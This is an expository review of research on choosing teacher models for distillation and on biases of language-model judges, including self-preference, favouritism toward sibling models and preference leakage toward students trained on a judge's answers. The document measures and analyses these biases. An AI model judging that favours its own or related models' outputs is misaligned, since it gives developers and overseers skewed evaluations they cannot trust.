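A weakness of the formula is that it depends on the zero point of the reward model's scores, which is arbitrary. If every score in the example were 5 points lower, the rewards would be 5 and 4, and CAR would be 1.47 for the first teacher and 1.43 for the second. This reverses their order, although the reward model's preferences are unchanged. When rewards are negative, a higher loss raises CAR instead of lowering it.

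Xu and colleagues tested CAR by using it to rank the 19 open teachers for each base model without training any students, then comparing this ranking with the one from the students' actual scores. Spearman's rho between the two rankings averaged 0.889 over the five base models. The best reward model used alone, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, reached 0.871.

The gain is small, and most of it comes from Qwen2.5-3B, whose rho rose from 0.746 to 0.811. The other four students gained less than 0.01 on average, and rho fell slightly for Llama 3.2 3B. With a weaker reward model, the adjustment lowered the average from 0.804 to 0.798.

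On this evidence, the reward accounts for nearly all of the predictive power. This is unsurprising because the reward model and the GPT-4 judges are both meant to estimate what people like. Compatibility is also a poor guide in at least one case. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct ought to be highly compatible with Qwen2-1.5B, the base model it came from, but it was the second-worst of the 19 teachers for that model.

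### Teachers compared on correct answers

Xu and colleagues did not study mathematics or complex reasoning in depth, and left open whether the paradox applies there. Later studies have tested this on problems with known answers, so a judge's preferences cannot affect the result.

A strong teacher can produce a poor student even when all the teacher's answers are correct. In *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) took nine teachers, including GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B, and three sets of mathematics problems, and kept only the problems that all nine had solved. For GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, that left 6,739 of 7,473. They then tuned Qwen2.5 students of three sizes on each teacher's solutions. The more accurate teachers still did not consistently produce the more accurate students.

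The choice of teacher can make a very large difference to the student. In *From Weeks to Hours*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) had six teachers answer the same 1,000 mathematics questions and tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set of answers. The first column of scores is the average of four tests, and the second is the largest of the four. The last column is the student's average loss, before tuning, on the beginning of each teacher's answers.

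| Teacher | Student's average | Student's MATH500 score | Loss on early tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 43.6% | 78.2% | 1.30 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 37.3% | 69.6% | 1.83 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 69.8% | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 24.9% | 55.9% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 14.7% | 42.1% | 1.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.5% | 34.6% | 1.77 |

Qwen3.6-27B is newer than QwQ-32B and comes from the same developer, but it was a far worse teacher. Its student solved none of the 30 problems on AIME 2025, and GPT-OSS-120B's student solved about 1%. Guha and colleagues found that the same student model scored 8% before any such training, so training with these two teachers may have lowered its score. But the test conditions differed, and 8% of 30 problems is only two or three.

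A stronger teacher can also produce a clearly better student. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) compared QwQ-32B and two versions of DeepSeek-R1 as teachers, using prompts from the OpenThoughts dataset. The later version of R1 was the strongest of the three, and its student did best across the reasoning benchmarks. All three teachers write long reasoning traces, whereas the six in the table come from four developers and begin their answers in different ways. Strength may be a better guide when the candidates answer in similar styles. But Guha and colleagues, who built OpenThoughts, found that a weaker teacher could produce a stronger student, so similar prompts don't guarantee the same result.

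A stronger teacher can also do worse in *pretraining distillation*, where the student learns from a teacher during its first, longer round of training, before instruction tuning. *Ministral 3* (2026) found that Mistral Small 3.1 was consistently a better teacher for its 14-billion-parameter model than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that making a teacher larger or training it for longer could make its student worse. These results don't depend on a judge's preferences among chat answers, but they also don't show which teacher to use for instruction tuning.

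### Predicting the result from a few tokens

Jin and colleagues also propose a way to choose a teacher that takes little compute. They prompt each candidate to explain a problem in its own words without solving it. They then measure the untrained student's loss on the first 100 tokens of the explanation, average this over many problems, and choose the teacher with the lowest average. They reason that if the teacher's language is already familiar to the student, training can focus on the solutions.

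Among the six teachers in the table, a lower loss on these explanations went with a better student. The special prompt was essential to this result. Loss on the first 100 tokens of the ordinary answers (last column) had almost no relation to student quality, and ranking the teachers from lowest loss to highest gives a rho of only 0.09 with the students' ranking. Some teachers start by restating the problem, while the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 models start solving it at once, so those 100 tokens contain different things.

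The method is fast because it doesn't require generating full answers or training a student for each candidate teacher. But the evidence for it comes from six teachers and one student, and with so few teachers a strong correlation can arise by chance.

*In Good GRACEs*, by Jin and colleagues, uses more information by examining the *gradients* of the teacher's answers, meaning the changes that training on each answer would make to the student's parameters. The method favours teachers whose answers are varied but do not require very large changes. The paper also confirmed that loss alone is only a coarse guide to the quality of an answer. However, every candidate teacher must first write full answers.

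### Choosing an answer for each question

A developer can use different teachers for different questions. Hu and colleagues collected solutions from 30 models and threw out the wrong ones, which left an average of about 27 correct solutions per question on GSM8K. They then chose among the correct solutions separately for each question.

Their method favours the solutions with the lowest *learning cost*, an estimate of how large a change each one would force on the student. Calculating the change exactly is expensive. They show that its squared size is a sum over pairs of tokens, which splits into pairs within the answer, pairs within the question, and pairs with one token from each. The question is the same for every candidate solution, and the part from within it hardly varies, so they drop it. The other two parts lead to this estimate:

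$$S = (1-\lambda)\, d_A^2\, \lVert \mu_A \rVert^2 + \lambda\, d_A d_Q\, (\mu_A \cdot \mu_Q)$$

$d_A$ and $d_Q$ are the student's average losses per token on the answer and the question. $\mu_A$ and $\mu_Q$ are the student's average internal states over the answer tokens and the question tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is larger when the answer tokens produce internal states similar to one another, and the second is larger when the answer's states resemble the question's.

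With $\lambda = 0.5$, $d_Q = 1$, $\lVert \mu_A \rVert^2 = 0.6$ and $\mu_A \cdot \mu_Q = 0.5$, the two terms for an answer with a loss of 0.5 add up to $0.075 + 0.125 = 0.20$. For a loss of 1.0, they add up to $0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55$. Doubling the loss nearly triples the sum because the first term contains the square of the loss.

For each question, the method picks a correct solution at random from the fifth with the lowest estimated cost. Always picking the lowest-cost solution worked less well, probably because the estimate is noisy. The method trains the student for three rounds and recalculates the costs for the updated student after each round.

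Hu and colleagues compared this method with seven other ways of selecting answers. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student averaged 60.3 across six tests with this method and 56.8 with the next best, the one from *In Good GRACEs*. The 3-billion-parameter student averaged 52.4 and 49.1, respectively.

The choice had a large effect on some tests, even though every mathematics solution in the training data was correct. On GSM8K, the 7B student scored 89.4% with the learning-cost method and between 19.6% and 22.0% with four of the others. This student was already instruction-tuned, so such low scores suggest that training on poorly chosen answers, even correct ones, can damage a model's existing abilities.

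None of the eight methods uses the strongest of the 30 teachers for every question, so the main comparison doesn't show how much a developer would lose by doing that. The instruction-following part of the experiment doesn't compare teachers, because Llama 3.3 70B wrote all ten candidate answers to each of the 80,000 instructions. It does show that choosing among candidate answers can help there too. On IFEval, where a program checks the answers, the 7B student scored 68.6 with the learning-cost method and at most 62.7 with any other.

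### When unfamiliar answers are better

CAR, Jin and colleagues' loss and Hu and colleagues' learning cost all favour answers to which the student already assigns a fairly high probability. Whether that is wise depends on the student's size and how long it trains. Dang and colleagues collected solutions from Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B for each of 12,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy of each student on the solutions to which it assigned the highest probability and another on those to which it assigned the lowest. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter students eventually learned more from the low-probability solutions, but the 1.5-billion-parameter student never did.

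The larger students needed more than one pass through the data to benefit from the unlikely solutions. After one pass, the 8B student did better with the likely solutions on nine of ten tests, but after five it did better with the unlikely ones on nine of ten. The 7B student also changed in this way on the science test GPQA. With likely solutions it scored 39.4% after one pass and no higher after five, while with unlikely ones it rose from 27.8% to 44.9%. The 3B student still did better with the likely solutions on every test.

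This could explain why compatibility appeared to matter in Xu and colleagues' experiment, where the main students had at most 4 billion parameters and trained for two passes. It fits less well with Hu and colleagues' 7B student, which did best with familiar answers after three passes, though three passes may have been too few for the unfamiliar answers to help. The candidates also differed, since Hu and colleagues chose among correct solutions from 30 teachers while Dang and colleagues chose between two teachers. Until someone tests both methods on the same data, a developer with a student of 7 or 8 billion parameters can't assume that the most familiar answers are best.

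### Where judges and correct answers disagree

In *MedPsy*, Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026) measured the same students both ways. They considered three teachers for the small medical models they were building for Tether, a company that wanted the models to run on phones and laptops.

Vitabile and colleagues used seven multiple-choice tests for checkable scores and HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, for open-ended answers. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, such as facts a reply should include or advice it should avoid, and a language model judges which criteria the reply meets. This gives the judge less freedom than asking it which of two answers is better. The researchers also repeated the grading with three different judges.

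| Candidate teacher | Multiple choice | HealthBench, CompassJudger-2-32B | HealthBench, Llama 3.3 70B | HealthBench, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3-235B | 74.8 | 77.0 | 71.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.7 | 69.7 | 63.0 | 52.3 |
| Fleming-R1-32B | 72.6 | 67.0 | 61.0 | 45.7 |

All three judges ranked the teachers in the same order, even though their scores for a single teacher differed by up to 21 points. GPT-OSS-120B, which was both a candidate and a judge, rated Baichuan above itself. Vitabile and colleagues chose Baichuan, which was the strongest on both measures.

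They then tested the choice of teacher by tuning three copies of one 4-billion-parameter student model on the same 170,000 prompts, changing only the teacher that wrote the answers.

| Source of the answers | Multiple choice | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3-235B | 63.0 | 71.0 |
| Fleming-R1-32B | 63.4 | 59.5 |
| Both, mixed | 63.4 | 60.0 |

Baichuan, the stronger teacher, was better than Fleming at writing replies to patients, and its student kept that advantage, scoring 11.5 points higher than Fleming's student on HealthBench. On multiple-choice exam questions, Baichuan had beaten Fleming by 2.3 points, but its student scored 0.4 points lower than Fleming's.

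The HealthBench gain may well be real, since a reply is better if it asks about symptoms or recommends urgent care when it should. Length could also have contributed, because a longer reply has more chances to meet the criteria. The choice of teacher made a large difference to HealthBench scores but hardly any to multiple-choice scores, so a developer who looked only at the multiple-choice scores would have had no reason to prefer the larger and more expensive teacher.

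The student that learned from both teachers scored barely higher on HealthBench than Fleming's student, when one might expect about 65, halfway between the other two students' scores. Vitabile and colleagues think the teachers' different styles of answer gave it a less coherent example to follow. This is a guess, since they tested only one mixture, but it is a reason to test a combination of teachers before assuming that the result will fall between theirs.

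## Do judges favour their own answers?

In the comparison of medical teachers, GPT-OSS-120B rated Baichuan's answers above its own, so a judge does not always favour its own answers. But on AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares other models' answers with its own, so even a mild bias towards its own answers would make every other model's win rate too low.

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers by more than their quality warrants. Suppose a strong model's answers are better than a weak model's in 90% of comparisons. If the strong model is the judge and picks its own answers 90% of the time, it may be judging well, but if it picks them 95% of the time, some of those wins are undeserved.

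### Can a judge recognise its own writing?

Benchmarks normally hide the models' names, so a judge that favours itself must be responding to something in the text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposed that judges recognise their own writing. Without training for the task, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own texts from those of people and other models more often than chance. When the researchers fine-tuned models, self-preference increased with the models' ability to recognise their own texts. Controlled experiments ruled out the most obvious alternative explanations.

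A discussion under the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests how a model could favour its own answers without recognising them. Suppose one copy of a model answers a subjective multiple-choice question and a second copy evaluates the answer. The second copy must in effect answer the question itself. It will tend to reach the same answer as the first and mark it correct, much as a person would approve of an answer from someone who shared their opinions.

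### Allowing for quality

To measure self-preference, a researcher needs to know how often the judge's answers deserve to win. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, estimate this with *gold judgments*, the combined verdicts of three models that are not being tested: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. If $\delta$ is the quality gap between the judge's answer and its rival's, and $b$ is the judge's bias towards its own answer, their measure is the average of

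$$\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)$$

This measure is the win rate that the judge gives itself minus the win rate that an unbiased judge would give it. If the answers are equally good, a bias of 0.4 raises the judge's win rate from 50% to 60%. If the judge's answer is far better, with a $\delta$ of 3, the same bias raises it only from 95.3% to 96.8%. Its values are therefore hard to compare between judges that faced different opponents.

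A model that rates its own answers higher than another model does may not be showing self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B's, while Llama, judging the same answers, gave Qwen 50.0%. The gold judges gave Qwen 54.5%, which is higher than Qwen's own figure. In contrast, DeepSeek-R1's 32B student gave itself 53.8%, while the gold judges gave it 49.0%.

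Gaps of a few points could come from errors in the gold judgments. On 100 requests, human annotators agreed with the gold verdict only 74% of the time, although the overall win rates were close, at 63% and 66%.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, warn against assuming that judges and people use a rating scale in the same way. Suppose people rate both a judge's answers and other models' answers 6 out of 10 on average, while the judge gives its own answers 8 and the others 7.5. The judge rates its own answers 2 points higher than people do, but 1.5 of those points are leniency towards every model, so only half a point is bias towards itself. Their statistical model estimates this half-point, using a third party's ratings to account for quality.

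A different approach is to compare only answers of equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, with each pair shown in both orders.

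The first column of figures shows how often the judge chose its own answer both times. The baseline shows how often the judge chose a designated answer both times when other models wrote both answers.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
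| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Seven of the 20 judges did poorly even on pairs where one answer was clearly better. Of the other 13, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured other models' answers by more than 8, and three were close to neutral.

The baseline can't remove a judge's general preferences about style, although Yang and colleagues say it removes these too. It counts every pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. A judge that favours bulleted lists and writes a lot of them will appear to favour its own answers, even if it would rate the same list as highly from any model. This would still give the judge's own model an unfair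 advantage on a leaderboard, but the cause would be the judge's preference for a style rather than who wrote the answers.

### Self-preference or poor judgment?

Judges sometimes favour their own answers because those answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that this was often the case for stronger models on mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, where a program can check which answers are correct.

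Questions with known answers also make it possible to separate deserved wins from undeserved ones. Let $a$ be the share of comparisons that the judge deserves to win, $d$ the chance that it chooses its own answer in those, and $u$ the chance that it does so when it deserves to lose. Its overall bias is

$$(1-a)u - a(1-d)$$

Suppose a judge's own answer deserves to win 60% of comparisons, and the judge chooses it in 90% of those and 40% of the rest. The judge wrongly favours its own answer in 16% of all comparisons and wrongly rejects it in 6%, so its overall bias is 10 percentage points. A judge that made more of both kinds of error could have an overall bias of zero if the two kinds were equally common.

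In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that even the undeserved wins are weak evidence of self-preference. A question that a judge got wrong is probably hard for it, so it may fail to spot a wrong answer from any model. So they replaced the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question and had the judge compare it with the same rival's answer. They count only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

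They applied this test to four earlier studies, including *Beyond the Surface* and the one by Panickssery and colleagues, using 37,448 evaluation pairs. Counting each judge on each dataset as one result, only 51% of the results remained statistically significant. On average, poor judgment accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured.

The new baseline reverses one of the main findings of *Beyond the Surface*. In that study, the smallest Qwen2.5 model had by far the largest bias, at 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version had a bias of 2.1 points. The table shows Roytburg and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 judges on the same AlpacaEval data.

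| Judge | Chose its own losing answer | Chose another model's losing answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest judge was no more accurate than chance, whoever had written the answer. If its answers deserved to win 8% of the time, choosing at random would give it a bias of 42 points on the earlier measure. The larger judges made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes favoured their own answers. The effect on a judge's win rate is smaller than the figures in the last column, because it applies only to comparisons that the judge's answer deserves to lose. If those made up 40% of the total, a bias of 11.9 points would add less than 5 points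 to the win rate.

The test most weakens the original evidence, which came from Panickssery and colleagues' study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges of news summaries. In the reproduction, both models chose other models' inferior summaries more often than their own, by 18 to 23 points.

Self-preference persisted. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 65% of the time and other models' wrong answers 42% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B showed a gap of 19 points. This fits *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (Feng, 2025), which reports that stronger models are better judges overall but overestimate their own accuracy, and that their judging suffers more on questions they got wrong. Reasoning before the verdict did not reliably reduce self-preference, and it increased it in some Qwen models.

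The baseline has weaknesses too. It matches answers on whether they lose to the rival, not on how badly, so a substitute may be a more convincing wrong answer than the judge's own. If the substitute comes from the judge's own model family, the comparison will also hide part of any preference the judge has for models in that family. Strong judges also make few errors to study, so Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point gap on MATH-500 is based on 20 questions.

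### Why rewording helps only in part

If judges favour their own answers because they recognise their own style, disguising the style should remove the bias. Mahbub and Feng tried this on multiple-choice questions about long reading passages by replacing words with synonyms and paraphrasing the answers, but it removed only part of the bias.

An example from Feng's presentation suggests why. The question is how a ship's crew navigated through an alien cosmos. One response is that they calculated the route, the other that they sighted alien stars, and each includes a reason from the text. Changing a few words makes the author harder to recognise, but a judge that would itself answer that the crew calculated the route will still prefer the response with that answer. Paraphrasing a wrong answer can therefore leave in place a mistake that the judge shares. On these questions, two of the three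 judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested showed no self-preference beyond their baseline, so there was little for rewording to remove.

*Beyond the Surface* had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same lively style. Measured self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the Llama 3.1 8B base model and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B one. Some of that fall may have occurred because the rewriting also improved the weaker answers. That would narrow the quality gap, which lowers the self-preference score of a judge that is only guessing.

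### Preference for relatives

A judge may also favour other models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of open models and 9,312 judgments, none of which involved the judge's own answers.

The table shows how often each family won under its own judge and under the other three. Because it compares different judges' verdicts on the same family, differences in quality between families aren't mistaken for bias. Comparing how a judge treats its own family with how it treats the others mixes bias with quality. That measure had a correlation of 0.95 with ability across the four families, and it made Qwen, whose answers were the strongest, look highly biased (16 points) and Yi, whose answers were the weakest, look unbiased (−0.4).

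| Family | Win rate with its own judge | Average with the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The Yi judge gave Yi about half the wins, while the other judges gave it far fewer. The average difference was 6.7 points, and it did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs. Part of the effect may be hidden, because the judges reversed 55.4% of their choices when the order of the answers changed, and each reversal counted as a tie. However, the average fell to 3.7 points without Qwen as a judge.

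The judges could predict answers from their own model family more easily, giving a typical token a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced their estimated preference for their own family by 61%. Predictability could therefore explain much of the preference, even if the judges did not recognise the author. But it may not be the cause, because shared training could make an answer both easier to predict and more likely to be preferred. In a small experiment, *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found only a slight preference for stories from the judge's own family.

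Tests of newer models use human votes as the standard. *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 2026) reports that judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. This figure is relative, so if voters chose a model's answers half the time, the model would choose them 85% of the time. According to Han and Kim, twelve models in the study judged 1,460 English-language battles from 2026, and most favoured both their own answers and those of sibling models.

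Some of that gap may come from preferences that the judges share. The twelve judges agreed with one another far more often than with the voters, and even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. At most two of the twelve could have written the answers in any battle, so self-preference cannot explain the other judges' choices. If judges in general favour a model's answers more than voters do, that model will seem to favour itself when compared with voters, even if it chooses its own answers no more often than the other judges do.

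Han and Kim's own results show the same difficulty. Compared with voters, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured Google's models by 15.5 points, but Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 also favoured them, by 12.6 points, and marked Anthropic's own models down by 10.4. Claude Opus 5.5 did favour Anthropic's models, by 10.1 points, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna favoured them most, by 24.5. Choosing a judge from a different company therefore does not guarantee a neutral one.

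## Do judges favour models trained on their own answers?

A judge can be closely related to a candidate from a different developer. LMSYS trained Vicuna on ChatGPT's answers, and AlpacaEval 2 judges it with GPT-4 Turbo, another OpenAI model. A judge that favours its own style may also favour models trained on answers in that style.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) coined the term for a judge's tendency to favour models trained on data from itself or a related model. Preference leakage is harder to guard against than self-preference because many developers don't disclose whose answers they trained on, whereas anyone can see when a judge is scoring its own answers.

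### Three teachers that also judge

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They tuned two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B, separately on each set of answers, producing six student models. They avoided the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral and Qwen because those might already have learned from another model's answers.

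For each base model, the three teachers then judged the students' answers to the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 prompts, comparing two students at a time. Two students with the same base model and training prompts differ mainly in their teacher. If each teacher rates its own student higher than the other teacher rates that student, that suggests leakage.

The *preference leakage score* measures this. Let $w_{ii}$ be student $i$'s win rate over student $j$ when its own teacher is the judge, $w_{ij}$ its win rate when $j$'s teacher is the judge, and $a_i$ the average of the two. Then

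$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii} - a_i}{a_i} + \frac{w_{jj} - a_j}{a_j}\right)$$

On AlpacaEval, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers beat one trained on Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 36.8% when Gemini judged. Its win rate under GPT-4o was 19.9% higher, in relative terms, than its average across the two judges (45.95%). The Gemini-trained model won 63.2% under Gemini and 44.9% under GPT-4o, so its win rate under Gemini was 16.9% higher than its average. The score is the mean of these two relative differences, 18.4%.

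When there are no ties, one student's wins are the other's losses, and the formula simplifies to

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{d}{s(2-s)}, \qquad d = w_{ii} - w_{ij}, \quad s = w_{ii} + w_{ij}$$

If a student wins 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the rival, then $d$ is 0.2, $s$ is 1, and the score is 20%. If it wins 80% and 60%, the gap is still 20 points, but the score is $0.2/(1.4 \times 0.6)$, or 23.8%. The same gap therefore gives a higher score when one student is much stronger.

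The score also combines two judges' biases. A score of 20% could mean that each judge adds 10 points to its own student's win rate, or that one judge adds 20 and the other adds none.

### Which judges show it

The table gives the scores for every pair of teachers, including three pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Li and colleagues added in a follow-up experiment.

| Teachers, also the judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 |
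|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 16.5% | 7.1% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 12.2% | 8.6% | 13.0% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama and Claude | −4.4% | −2.6% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large score in their main experiment involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama, the only pair in that experiment without Gemini, scored close to zero with both base models. The follow-up weakens this objection, because GPT-4o and Claude scored 9% to 13%.

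Each score is roughly the sum of two biases, so six pairs are enough to estimate a bias for each of the four judges. The best fit to the scores, averaged over the two benchmarks, gives Gemini a bias of about 16 points with the Mistral students and 19 with the Qwen students. GPT-4o's bias is about 7 with both, and Claude's and Llama's are between −3 and 1. The fit misses some scores by 5 points, so the figure for GPT-4o is uncertain, but most of the leakage seems to come from Gemini.

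Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. This fits Llama's result here but not Claude's. Li and colleagues suggest that a teacher with a distinctive style gives its students more to copy, but they did not measure how distinctive each teacher's style was.

Chance is unlikely to explain the large scores. On Arena-Hard, the scores for all the original pairs with Gemini were clearly above zero when the researchers resampled the prompts, although the Mistral score for Llama and Gemini was 7.4% in this test instead of 13.1%. Rewriting the judges' instructions changed the AlpacaEval scores by less than 3 points, but raised one Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7%. In a Chinese version of the experiment, the average score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English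 for the same base model.

### What the score cannot separate

A positive score means that two judges disagree in a particular direction. It doesn't show which judge is wrong, because the calculation includes no human verdicts. The calculation also leaves out the third judge, which compared the same answers and had not provided training data for either student model.

A careless judge can produce a positive score without favouring either student. Suppose student A deserves to win 30% of comparisons with student B. B's teacher judges accurately and gives A 30%, while A's teacher picks winners at random and gives A 50%. The score is $0.2/(0.8 \times 1.2)$, or 20.8%. If A were the stronger student, the same random judging would make the score negative. Carelessness alone can't explain the worked example from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o and Gemini each picked its own student as the overall winner.

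Li and colleagues made a small check against human judgement. Three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions and decided each comparison by majority vote. By this standard, Gemini had the strongest bias towards its own students, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama, the same order as in the fit above. A win rate from 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the check is stronger evidence about Gemini's bias than about that of the other two judges.

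### How close the relation has to be

The next experiments used only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. That pair had the highest average leakage score for Mistral, so the results show how leakage varies where it is strong, but not how much to expect from a typical judge.

| Relation between the judge and the teacher | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
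| Teacher is the judge's student, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Teacher is the judge's student, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral student trained on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the training answers for a new Mistral student. Leakage barely fell in this second generation. A developer who trains on answers from a freely available student model could therefore gain an advantage with the judge that student learned from, without ever having used the judge's own output.

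In the last two rows, the training answers still came from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The same-series judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the different-series judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues explain the fall from 8.9% to 2.8% by differences in the models' design and training data. But the older judges were also weaker, and a judge that often guesses will give both students close to 50%, which shrinks the gap regardless of the judge's preferences.

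A later test suggests that using a newer generation of the judge model doesn't always remove the problem. Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 as the judge because Gemini 1.5 had been withdrawn. Before they altered any answers, GPT-4o and Gemini still had a score of 17.5%.

### What the student inherits

That later test was meant to find out which features of an answer carry the leakage. Qwen3-8B rewrote the students' answers to neutralise their style, formatting or wording while keeping the meaning.

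| Answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Formatting removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Removing style or formatting roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini, but lowered it by less than a quarter for Llama and Gemini. Even these reductions may overstate the effect of the feature removed, because passing both answers through the same model makes them more alike in many ways, which leaves the judges less to disagree about.

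Some of the remaining leakage may come from the answers' content. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), 9 judges scored 39 models on difficult exam questions, and every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself. A student may repeat its teacher's factual mistakes, and the teacher will probably mark them correct regardless of formatting. For similar reasons, *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns against treating a judge's agreement with a related model as independent confirmation.

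The judges didn't seem to recognise their students' answers when asked. When shown one answer and asked whether a student of theirs had written it, they were right between 41.0% and 53.2% of the time. When shown two and asked which was their student's, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%. Guessing would give 50% on the second task, so Llama could apparently tell the answers apart to some extent, but usually attributed the wrong one to its student.

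By contrast, after training on labelled examples, BERT, a small language model from 2018, correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer in 82.4% of cases, compared with about 33% for guessing. The students' answers therefore carried traces of their teachers. The judges had no labelled examples to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show that BERT is better at noticing these traces. As with self-preference, a judge could favour the traces without recognising their source.

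The training method made a large difference:

- Ordinary supervised tuning on the teacher's answers gave the average score of 23.6%.
- With direct preference optimisation (DPO), it was 5.2%.
- When the researchers did no tuning and only put four of the teacher's answers in the prompt as examples, it was −2.7%.

The DPO result does not show that DPO itself is safer. In that experiment, the student first learned from human-written answers, and the teacher then only chose between pairs of existing answers. The student learned something about the teacher's preferences but never trained on text the teacher wrote for it. Leakage could be much greater if a developer used DPO with the teacher's own answers as the chosen ones.

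Real training sets often mix several sources, so Li and colleagues also replaced part of the teacher's data with answers written either by humans or by various other models. The teacher's share was 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%. The score rose with that share, and they found no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared.

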